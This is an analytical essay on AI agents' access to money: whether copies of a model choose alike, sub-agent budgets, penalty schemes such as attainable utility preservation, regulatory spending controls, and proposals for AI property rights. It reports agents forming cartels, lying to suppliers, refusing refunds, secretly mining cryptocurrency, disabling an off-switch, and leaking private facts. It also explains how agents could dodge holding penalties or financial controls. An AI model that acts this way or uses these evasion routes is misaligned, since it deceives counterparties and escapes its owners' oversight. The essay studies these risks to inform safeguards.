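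Tests of newer models have found similar patterns. In its poster for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, which covers Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, the team again warns that demand could concentrate on a few sellers. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found that shopping agents strongly favor the first option they see, and that different models' responses to marketing partly overlap.

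*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) is the most detailed newer test. It simulated 50 agents with different priorities, such as cost or reliability, that each chose among 20 trucking companies every day for 30 days. When all the agents ran on GPT-5.4-mini, the most popular company drew between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices on the first day, depending on the run. An even split would have given each company 2.5.

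When choosing among the same 20 companies, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all picked the same company most often. When Ezaki and colleagues divided the 50 agents among the three models, demand was slightly less concentrated than with GPT-5.4-mini alone, but the difference could have been due to chance. Counting only the agents that run on one model can therefore miss agents on other models that make the same choice.

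The agreement didn't last. In one run, the favorite had 74 percent of first choices on the first day, but it soon ran out of trucks and raised its prices, and its share fell to about 12 percent. A company that sells data or software can serve far more customers at once, so demand for its products might stay concentrated for longer.

Agreement between models also varies by product. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, asked leading models for recommendations in 161 product categories, and they all shared one dominant first choice in 28. For coding agents, the models tended to favor their own makers' products. Anthropic's models chose Claude Code, and OpenAI's chose Codex. This is a reason to total agents' spending by the company that made their models, because agents running on different models from one company could all favor the same company. Some GPT models recommended Claude,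 however, so the bias isn't uniform.

Correlated mistakes make a large group of copies less diverse than its size suggests. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, ten agents forecast the answers to 50 questions. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.68 between agents on the same model and 0.40 between agents on different ones. The number of independent forecasters that N agents are worth is

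N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

In forecasting, ten agents running the same model count as about 1.4 independent forecasters, while ten running different models count as about 2.2. Even a million copies of one model would count as only about 1.5. These figures don't measure how strongly the same agents' purchases would correlate.

### Similar choices and deliberate coordination

Copies of a model can make the same choice without trying to, but they can also try to match each other, even if they can't communicate. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) separated these two effects by giving 301 people and 16 AI models 12 simple tasks, such as naming a city or a color. One group only had to give a valid answer. Another was offered a reward for matching a partner's answer, and a third for giving a different one. The table shows how often two partners agreed.

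| Partners | No reward for matching or differing | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

The first column measures how similar the models' answers were when they weren't trying to match. The rise in the second shows that they adjusted their answers when they were. Asked for any positive number, they answered 1 about 6 percent of the time, and 79 percent of the time when they had to match. The third column suggests that telling copies to spread out would reduce overlap but leave a good deal of it. Naming a city involves no spending, so agents might agree less when they are spending money for customers with different needs.

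Agents that can communicate can coordinate in more elaborate ways. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing vending machines at the same location and can email each other under pseudonyms. In all six of its games, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel, an agreement among competitors to keep prices up. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part.

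A cartel can raise its members' income without raising anyone's spending limit. Suppose three agents each run a vending machine that sells 100 cans of soda a week at $2.50, and they agree to charge $3.00. If customers still buy as many cans, they pay a combined $150 more a week. No balance changes and no payment occurs when the agents make the agreement.

Agents in the arena did not reliably keep their agreements. In games between Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi one. When a cartel's members keep cheating, their combined sales overstate its power over prices.

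The change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. Opus 5.5 played only four games, against GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, which may have been less likely to join a cartel. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson said it was unclear whether the models in the earlier games recognized that they were in an experiment. Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers, so its refusal to collude doesn't show that it was generally honest.

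Copies of a model that deliberately coordinate can buy things that copies merely making similar choices can't. If a data license costs $10,000 and each copy has $100, no copy could buy it alone, even if a million of them wanted it, but a hundred could buy it by pooling their money. When copies can communicate and transfer money to each other, the sum of their limits is therefore a better guide to what they could buy.

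### Sub-agents with their own budgets

Agents can start other agents, called sub-agents, to work on parts of a task. This can multiply an owner's total exposure if each sub-agent gets a new spending limit. Suppose a company gives an agent a $100 limit, and the agent starts ten sub-agents with $100 each. The group can spend $1,100. If each sub-agent starts ten more on the same terms, there are 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 agents, and together they can spend $11,100 without any of them exceeding its own limit.

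The company can prevent this by making the first agent's $100 cover the whole group. One way is to divide the money in advance. The agent might give each of its ten sub-agents $10, and a sub-agent that creates others would have to share its $10 with them. The group can't spend more than $100 in total, but a sub-agent that needs $30 for a report would have only $10, even if the other nine had spent nothing.

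The agents could instead all draw on one $100 budget. The sub-agent could then buy its $30 report, leaving $70 for the others. As with simultaneous payments from one wallet, the payment system has to reserve the $30 before it approves any other agent's purchase.

Approval thresholds should also cover the whole group, because sub-agents could split a large purchase among themselves. The company would notice the total only if it grouped purchases by task or by owner. The sub-agents all work for the same owner, who has to pay whatever they spend, so the customer's deployment is a better unit of account for them than the single copy.

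### The case against adding up all the copies

Adding up the money available to every copy of a model is harder to justify, because the copies serve different customers. One may be buying a family's groceries while another renews a law firm's software. Neither has permission to spend money on the other's task, and the provider can't simply withdraw their combined $100 million to build a factory. Treating that sum as one buyer's budget would greatly exaggerate what anyone could do with it.

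Customers' instructions also make copies of the same model behave differently. In the freight simulation, agents told to prioritize cost ended one run paying an average price of 0.50 on the simulation's scale, while those told to prioritize reliability paid 1.48. Allouah and colleagues found that telling shopping agents to ignore a listing's position and focus on price made them much more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" badge, though they still favored some positions on the page.

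Even when copies agree, they may just be making a sensible choice. In the runs that compared the three models, the favorite trucking company was the cheapest of the highly reliable established ones, so human buyers might well have chosen it too. Suppose 80 percent of customers would have picked a seller themselves, and their agents send it 90 percent of the $100 million. The seller receives $90 million, but the agents have changed where only $10 million of it goes.

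The total money controlled by a model's copies matters only to the extent that their choices move together, which depends on the decision. There is some evidence that agents' demand is more uniform than people's, but *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), a review of research on AI shoppers, describes it as early. Even if copies tended to choose the same toothpaste, a bank couldn't infer from that whether a million copies would all move their customers' savings on the same day. To find out, someone would have to give many copies that decision, with realistic differences in their customers' instructions, and count how many made the same choice.

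## Does limiting an agent's money limit its power?

An owner who can count an agent's money can also restrict that money. The simplest way is a spending cap, enforced by software outside the agent. A developer could instead subtract points from the agent's score for holding more money than it needs. A more ambitious design subtracts points whenever an action changes what the agent could achieve, with or without money. An agent can comply with some of these restrictions without losing much power.

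### A cap outside the agent

*AESP*, for example, sets thorough limits on an agent's spending. Before signing a payment, it checks the payment's size, timing, recipient, blockchain and transaction type, whether the agent has paid this recipient before, how much money would remain, and the total budget. If a payment fails any of these eight checks, the owner has to approve it.

The checks work only if the agent has no other way to sign a payment. They also have to take the amount and recipient from the payment itself, because a hijacked agent could describe a $5,000 transfer as a $5 one. The agent must not be able to edit the rules or the running totals.

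A spending cap also works only if costs are known in time to enforce it. Khan describes a gateway for AI models, LiteLLM, that determines what a request cost only after the model has answered, so it can refuse the next request but can't stop the one that exceeds the cap.

### A penalty for holding money

A cap restricts what an agent can pay, whatever its goals. A penalty changes the goals instead. Suppose a developer trains an agent to maximize

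reward = task reward − λ × (balance above a baseline),

where λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. The baseline is $5,000, λ is 0.01 points per dollar, and the penalty applies once, at the end of the task. An agent that finishes with $6,000 loses 10 points for the extra $1,000.

The agent can avoid the penalty by returning the $1,000 to its owner, as the developer wanted, or by spending it on prepaid credit from a cloud computing company. Buying the credit lowers its balance to $5,000, but the agent can still rent $1,000 worth of servers at any time. If it can resell the credit for $900, it also keeps most of its ability to buy anything else.

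If the developer counted prepaid credit as money, the agent could still stock up on goods, pay a supplier in advance, or commission software that has no resale value but makes it more capable. It could also throw the money away, which would reduce its power but wouldn't help its owner.

Even an agent that can't hide its money may decide to keep it. If an extra $1,000 would let it earn 15 more points on its task and the penalty for holding that money is 10 points, it gains 5 points by keeping it. The penalty therefore discourages holding money but doesn't limit how much the agent can hold.

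### A penalty for changing what the agent could do

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method in *Conservative Agency*, penalizes changes in the agent's abilities directly. Turner and colleagues give the agent a main task and a set of side goals, which it never has to pursue. For each action a in state s, the penalty is

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could do at side goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing for one step, and Σ means adding up the results for all the side goals. The agent then maximizes

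R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s),

where R is the task reward and scale(s) is the sum of Qᵢ(s, ∅), the agent's total attainable utility if it does nothing. Dividing by the scale makes the penalty a proportion, so it doesn't depend on the units of the side goals.

To see how this handles prepaid credit, suppose an agent has $5,000 and a customer offers it another $1,000 in cash, which it must accept now or lose. The agent has three side goals: renting servers, buying advertisements and hiring freelancers. Its attainable utility for each goal is the number of dollars it could spend on that goal. If it does nothing, that number is 5,000 for each goal, so the scale is the total, 15,000. Taking the cash adds 1,000 to each, a total change of 3,000. With λ set to 50, the penalty is 50 × 3,000/15,000 = 10 points, the same as under the money penalty.

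| What the agent does | Money penalty | AUP penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the offer | 0 | 0 |
| Takes $1,000 in cash and keeps it | 10 | 10 |
| Takes the cash, then buys server credit | 0 | 15.6 |
| Takes $1,000 of server credit instead of cash | 0 | 3.3 |

The trick fails against AUP in this example. The agent still gets the penalty for taking the cash, and buying the credit adds another 5.6 points because the agent can no longer spend that $1,000 on advertisements or freelancers. The penalty for taking credit directly is smaller than the penalty for taking cash, which makes sense because credit is less flexible.

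However, the result depends on which side goals are on the list. If the only ones were buying advertisements and hiring freelancers, the agent would not be penalized for taking server credit. In Turner and colleagues' small grid worlds, as few as five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent side effects. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) later reported good results in a larger game world with just one. An economy offers far more ways to store power than either setting did, so a random list might miss the one an agent uses.

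AUP can also fail to penalize gains that the agent could postpone. If the customer's offer stays open until tomorrow, an agent that does nothing today can still take the money then, so taking it today barely changes its attainable utility and incurs almost no penalty. Turner and colleagues describe the same problem with an off-switch that the agent has two steps to disable. Disabling it at the first step incurs a penalty of only 1 before scaling, when the penalty would be 250 if the comparison were with being shut down. In their tests, a version that learned from experience did disable the switch. Their remedy is to simulate several steps of inaction after each choice and compare the results. In the customer's case, that would reveal the gain as long as the simulation ran past the offer's deadline.

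AUP also penalizes a purchasing agent for spending money as instructed. If the agent spends $1,000 of its $5,000 on gloves at its owner's request, it loses 10 points because it can no longer spend that money on the side goals. A λ high enough to stop the agent from gaining power could therefore also stop it from doing its job. In the grid worlds, agents with λ above 1 never finished the task.

AUP is still more useful for describing what a good penalty would measure than for penalizing an actual agent with a bank card. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts it to language-model agents by replacing the attainable utilities, which are too hard to calculate, with scores from other evaluators, such as smaller models.

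### What agents do when the balance is the goal

*Vending-Bench 2* rewards models for holding money, rather than penalizing them, by scoring them on their final bank balance. In September 2026, Andon Labs described how three models raised their balances.

Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had been paying by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were roughly what its previous distributor had charged "for months", although it had used that distributor for only about three weeks. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a discounted price it had requested but not received. That supplier matched the invented price.

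Grok 4.7 lied about a rival's price, wrote a policy in its notes of hiding duplicate shipments, and refused most customers' refund requests. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that a supplier had never charged it for. Opus 5.5 also refused customers' refund requests.

Andon Labs called a false statement a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose, so the lies were not just slips of memory. But a model doesn't have to lie to do well. GPT-6 Astra had the highest balance of the models Andon Labs compared, and Andon Labs says it never lied.

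A spending cap wouldn't have prevented any of this. An agent that refuses a refund or keeps goods it hasn't paid for spends too little, so its payment record looks frugal. The balance is also a poor goal for an honest agent, since it can reward doing nothing, as it did in Make Me a Million-Bench.

### Do agents keep to their budgets?

An owner might not need to enforce a limit if agents reliably obeyed one. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 models real USDC to buy data from simulated sellers. The models passed 94 percent of the runs that tested buying on a tight budget (304 of 324), but only 66 percent of those with dishonest sellers. When a seller asked them to pay again for something they had already bought, they did so in 52 of 108 cases.

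Keeping to a budget and spending it well are separate skills. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed every budget task but paid again all nine times a seller asked it to, while Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests.

In one task with a budget of 2.4 cents, Sonnet paid a tenth of a cent for a document it had already bought and spent 1.3 cents in total. Opus refused to pay again, bought the document from another seller for one cent, and spent 2.2 cents in total. Chen and colleagues passed Opus and failed Sonnet. Sonnet would score better on total spending alone, but paying dishonest sellers whenever they ask is a bad habit for an agent with a larger budget.

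The budgets were tiny and each model tried each task only once. Chen and colleagues also work for BlockRun, which runs the gateway they used to access the models. Even so, the gap between the two kinds of task is too large to dismiss.

Other tests suggest that agents are poor at judging how much they need to spend. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, stopped five models partway through tasks and asked how much more of their budget they would need. The budgets were mostly in tokens, but one task involved running a warehouse with a budget in dollars. On every task, every model underestimated more often than it overestimated. In attempts that eventually failed, the models still usually predicted success after using 60 percent of the budget. Stopping when a model first declared its task impossible would have saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens in failed attempts, but it would also have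 prevented a few successes.

A bigger budget can also encourage waste. In *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026), three models spent more as their budgets grew, even on 72 tasks they could solve with cheap information. But on 115 tasks that needed expensive research, GPT-5.4 rarely paid for it, even when the budget was large enough. In *ComboShoppingBench* (2026), when customers asked shopping agents to spend "around" a certain amount, 36 percent of the agents' baskets fell below the acceptable range.

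How well a model keeps to a budget also depends on its training. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), a small model stayed within its token budget in fewer than half of its attempts, and training it with rewards for keeping to budgets raised that share. An owner can't assume that a model has had such training.

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) provides the most direct comparison of stated and enforced limits. It tested coding agents with caps on tokens, telling some agents their cap and giving others a similar sentence with no information in it. When the caps were enforced, knowing the limit didn't help. The informed agents solved 2.8 and 4.2 percentage points fewer problems under the two caps, though only the result for the tighter cap was statistically clear. Enforcement determined what the agents could achieve,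 and the same may be true of money, which is another reason to put limits in the payment system and not just in the prompt.

### Denton's proposal

Regulators could enforce spending limits across the whole financial system, not just on one owner's payment card. Denton starts from the problem that an AI agent running on cloud services in several countries may have no single off-switch. Governments can restrict the chips needed to train powerful models, but this does little to control a model that already exists.

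Access to money can make an existing model more capable by letting it hire people, rent computers to run copies of itself, or buy advertisements to change people's opinions. It is also a practical point of control. Financial activity can be measured and detected, access to it can be denied, and it is concentrated in relatively few firms, so a regulator could set precise limits and enforce them through those firms.

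Banks already use these properties to enforce sanctions and laws against money laundering. Denton suggests extending the approach to AI agents by requiring the wallets they control to be registered, capping the value or number of their payments, restricting what they can buy, and flagging unusual activity. In high-risk situations, authorities could also cut agents off from payments. People would keep their existing financial freedom, and regulators could relax the rules for agents if the risks turned out to be small.

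Registration is probably the weakest part of this plan. A rule for agents' wallets works only if payment firms know which wallets agents control, but owners already give agents ordinary cards that look like anyone else's. Caps on each wallet also encourage owners to open more wallets, much as approval thresholds encourage officials to keep purchases below them. A bank can still cut off a suspicious account's payments without first proving that an AI controls it.

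### Can an agent do much without financial access?

Denton claims that AI systems without financial access "cannot act at a meaningful scale", at least in today's economy. This is plausible for projects that depend on buying a lot of things. An agent trying to build a factory, or to run thousands of copies of itself without its owner's help, would need some way to pay.

Many agents don't need to buy what they use, because their owners already pay for their computing and give them access to company systems. An agent can approve $3 million of invoices a month without having a wallet of its own that someone could freeze. An agent with a stolen password could delete a company's records without making a payment, and one with a large audience could affect the price of a cryptocurrency with a single post.

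An agent may also find its own source of funds. According to Marino and Juels, researchers at Alibaba found that one of their agents had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had told it to. Mining turns computing power into money without requiring a customer or employer. The agent would still need somewhere to spend the money, so the case doesn't refute Denton, but it shows that an agent given no money may still acquire some.

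His claim is therefore too broad. Denying an agent access to money limits its ability to buy resources and grow, but does much less to limit the harm it can do with the resources and permissions it already has.

### Cryptocurrency

An agent could get around Denton's controls by using cryptocurrency, which it can hold without a bank account. He replies that most hiring and purchasing still takes place in the regulated financial system, so the agent will eventually need to convert its cryptocurrency to ordinary money. Regulators can monitor the exchanges that do this. He also expects decentralized networks to develop central points, such as large exchanges and the companies that issue stablecoins. He concedes that some cryptocurrency may remain hard to control and require new methods.

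Marino and Juels are more worried. They agree that exchanges are a point of control, but note that an agent could choose an exchange in a country with weak rules, use a stablecoin with lax identity checks, or hide its transactions with a mixing service. As more sellers accept stablecoins, agents may not need an exchange at all. The x402 sellers already accept stablecoins for data, software services and answers from AI models, which covers much of what an agent might want to buy.

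Smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that can hold money and pay it out automatically, add a different risk. Usually nobody can change them after they are published. An agent could use one to run a pyramid scheme, which might keep taking money from victims after the agent's owner shut the agent down. An agent could also use one to offer a reward for a crime. The person who committed the crime wouldn't have to trust the agent to pay, or even know that an AI had made the offer.

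A cap on the agent's wallet would limit how much the agent could put into such a contract, but not how much the contract could collect from other people. Marino and Juels recommend spending limits along with other safeguards, including wallets that need a person's signature and smart contracts with an off-switch. They acknowledge that some stablecoin issuers can freeze funds, which supports Denton's view that control points remain.

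For now, Denton's case seems stronger for stablecoins than for cryptocurrency in general, because an issuer can freeze a stablecoin wherever it is held, while no company can do the same to bitcoin.

### The case for letting AI systems own property

Denton wants to limit what AI systems can do with money, as do Marino and Juels. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that future AI systems should be able to own money. They mean systems at least as capable as people, with goals that partly conflict with ours, not today's shopping agents. They want the law to let such systems hold property, make contracts and sue people who wrong them, as companies can.

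Their argument starts with a simple game in which people and an AI system each choose whether to attack the other. The payoffs are illustrative.

| | AI attacks | AI doesn't attack |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People don't attack** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. An attacker gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks. Both therefore attack and each get 1,000, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Salib and Goldstein think we are heading for one because current law lets companies switch off or alter an AI system whose goals differ from theirs, which gives the system a reason to resist.

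Over many years, an AI system and its human trading partners could gain far more from enforceable trades than either side could seize in a fight. Suppose a seller values something at 1 and a buyer values it at 6. If they trade at a price of 3, the seller gains 2 and the buyer gains 3. Without an enforceable contract, each would do better to take what the other offers and give nothing back, so neither risks the deal. A court that punishes cheating makes the trade worthwhile for both.

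Property rights would also make an AI system richer, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it could spend the money on weapons or on making itself more intelligent. They propose that it should lose its rights if it uses its wealth to become more able to harm people. They also argue that withholding rights wouldn't keep a capable system weak, because it could still copy itself across the internet or persuade people to help it.

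Trade doesn't guarantee peace even in their model. If each side expects the other to attack, attacking first is still the best response. Peace also requires the system to be powerful enough to be a threat but not so powerful that it could win easily. In the most dangerous case, an AI system cooperates while it is weak, uses its property to grow stronger, and attacks once it no longer needs people.

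Guive argues in *The case for AI property rights* that an AI system with savings would have a reason to protect property law, and that seizing people's property would weaken the law that protects its own. This argument doesn't depend on people having anything to trade. It does assume that the AI system couldn't take people's property while keeping its own secure, which human history gives some reason to doubt.

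Salib and Goldstein argue that even an AI system that is better than people at everything would gain from trading with people and leaving less valuable work to them, because its time would be limited. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI Rights for Human Safety* replies that copying an AI system costs almost nothing, so there could soon be a specialized AI for every job. Computing power and energy would still limit the number of copies, but the commenter doubts that this would protect human workers for long.

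The two sides differ mainly in their assumptions. Denton assumes that payment firms can identify agents and cut them off before they become too powerful or find another source of funds. Salib and Goldstein assume that AI systems will have goals of their own, respond rationally to incentives, and believe that people will honor their rights. In their model, conflict is almost certain without those rights. If people can keep AI systems under control by other means, giving the systems property adds a risk for little benefit.

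The proposals are partly compatible. To stop an AI system from using its property to become more dangerous, someone would have to see what it buys and be able to block some purchases, and Denton's controls would allow both. Rights might also be compatible with shutting a system down. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that courts could weigh an AI system's rights against people's safety, as they already do when human rights conflict.

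For today's agents, the case for caps is much stronger. The money belongs to their owners, who are entitled to limit how an agent spends it. There is also little evidence that letting current agents own money would make them more cooperative.

### What tight limits cost

A very tight limit can block a purchase the agent's task depends on, and approving every payment takes up the owner's time.

Approval is especially expensive for small payments. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) found that the median payment in their data was $0.007 and that having a person review one cost about $1, or 143 times as much. Their fraud detector also flagged 6.5 percent of honest payments. If an agent made 10,000 honest payments of the median size, it would spend $70, and reviewing the 650 false alarms would cost about $650.

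A cap on total spending suits such payments better. An owner who lets the agent spend $70 a month without review can lose at most that much through the account, which is much less than checking the flagged payments would cost.

Many people seem willing to approve larger purchases themselves, despite the inconvenience. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74 percent would let an agent handle routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let it complete a purchase by itself. People who keep this control save less time, but the agent still helps them search and compare.

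### Which harms a cap limits

A spending cap limits how much money an owner can lose through the account it covers, provided the system counts every payment in time. It works whether the cause is a thief, a software fault, a dishonest seller or the agent's own bad judgment. A cap could have reduced the losses from the theft of AIxbt's cryptocurrency and from Lobstar Wilde's mistaken tip, even if nobody had predicted either.

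Limiting an agent's money doesn't limit the harm it can do with each dollar, because a dangerous purchase, such as a list of security flaws, may cost no more than a harmless one, such as a table of freight rates. Restricting which sellers the agent can use and which products it can buy can help reduce this risk.

Agents can do some kinds of harm without spending money. Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026) describes a test in which six assistants tried to recover £350 for a train ticket after the refund deadline. The recipients of their messages were simulated, so nobody was harmed. Over 15 simulated days, Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages, including 50 to the office of a member of Parliament. Claude Fable 5.1 told five organizations about the user's mother's illness and falsely claimed it was the reason for the late request. Three assistants threatened to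 go to court.

A spending cap of zero wouldn't have stopped any of these messages. The owner would have needed a limit on how many emails the assistant could send, a rule about which private facts it could share, and a requirement to ask before making a legal threat.
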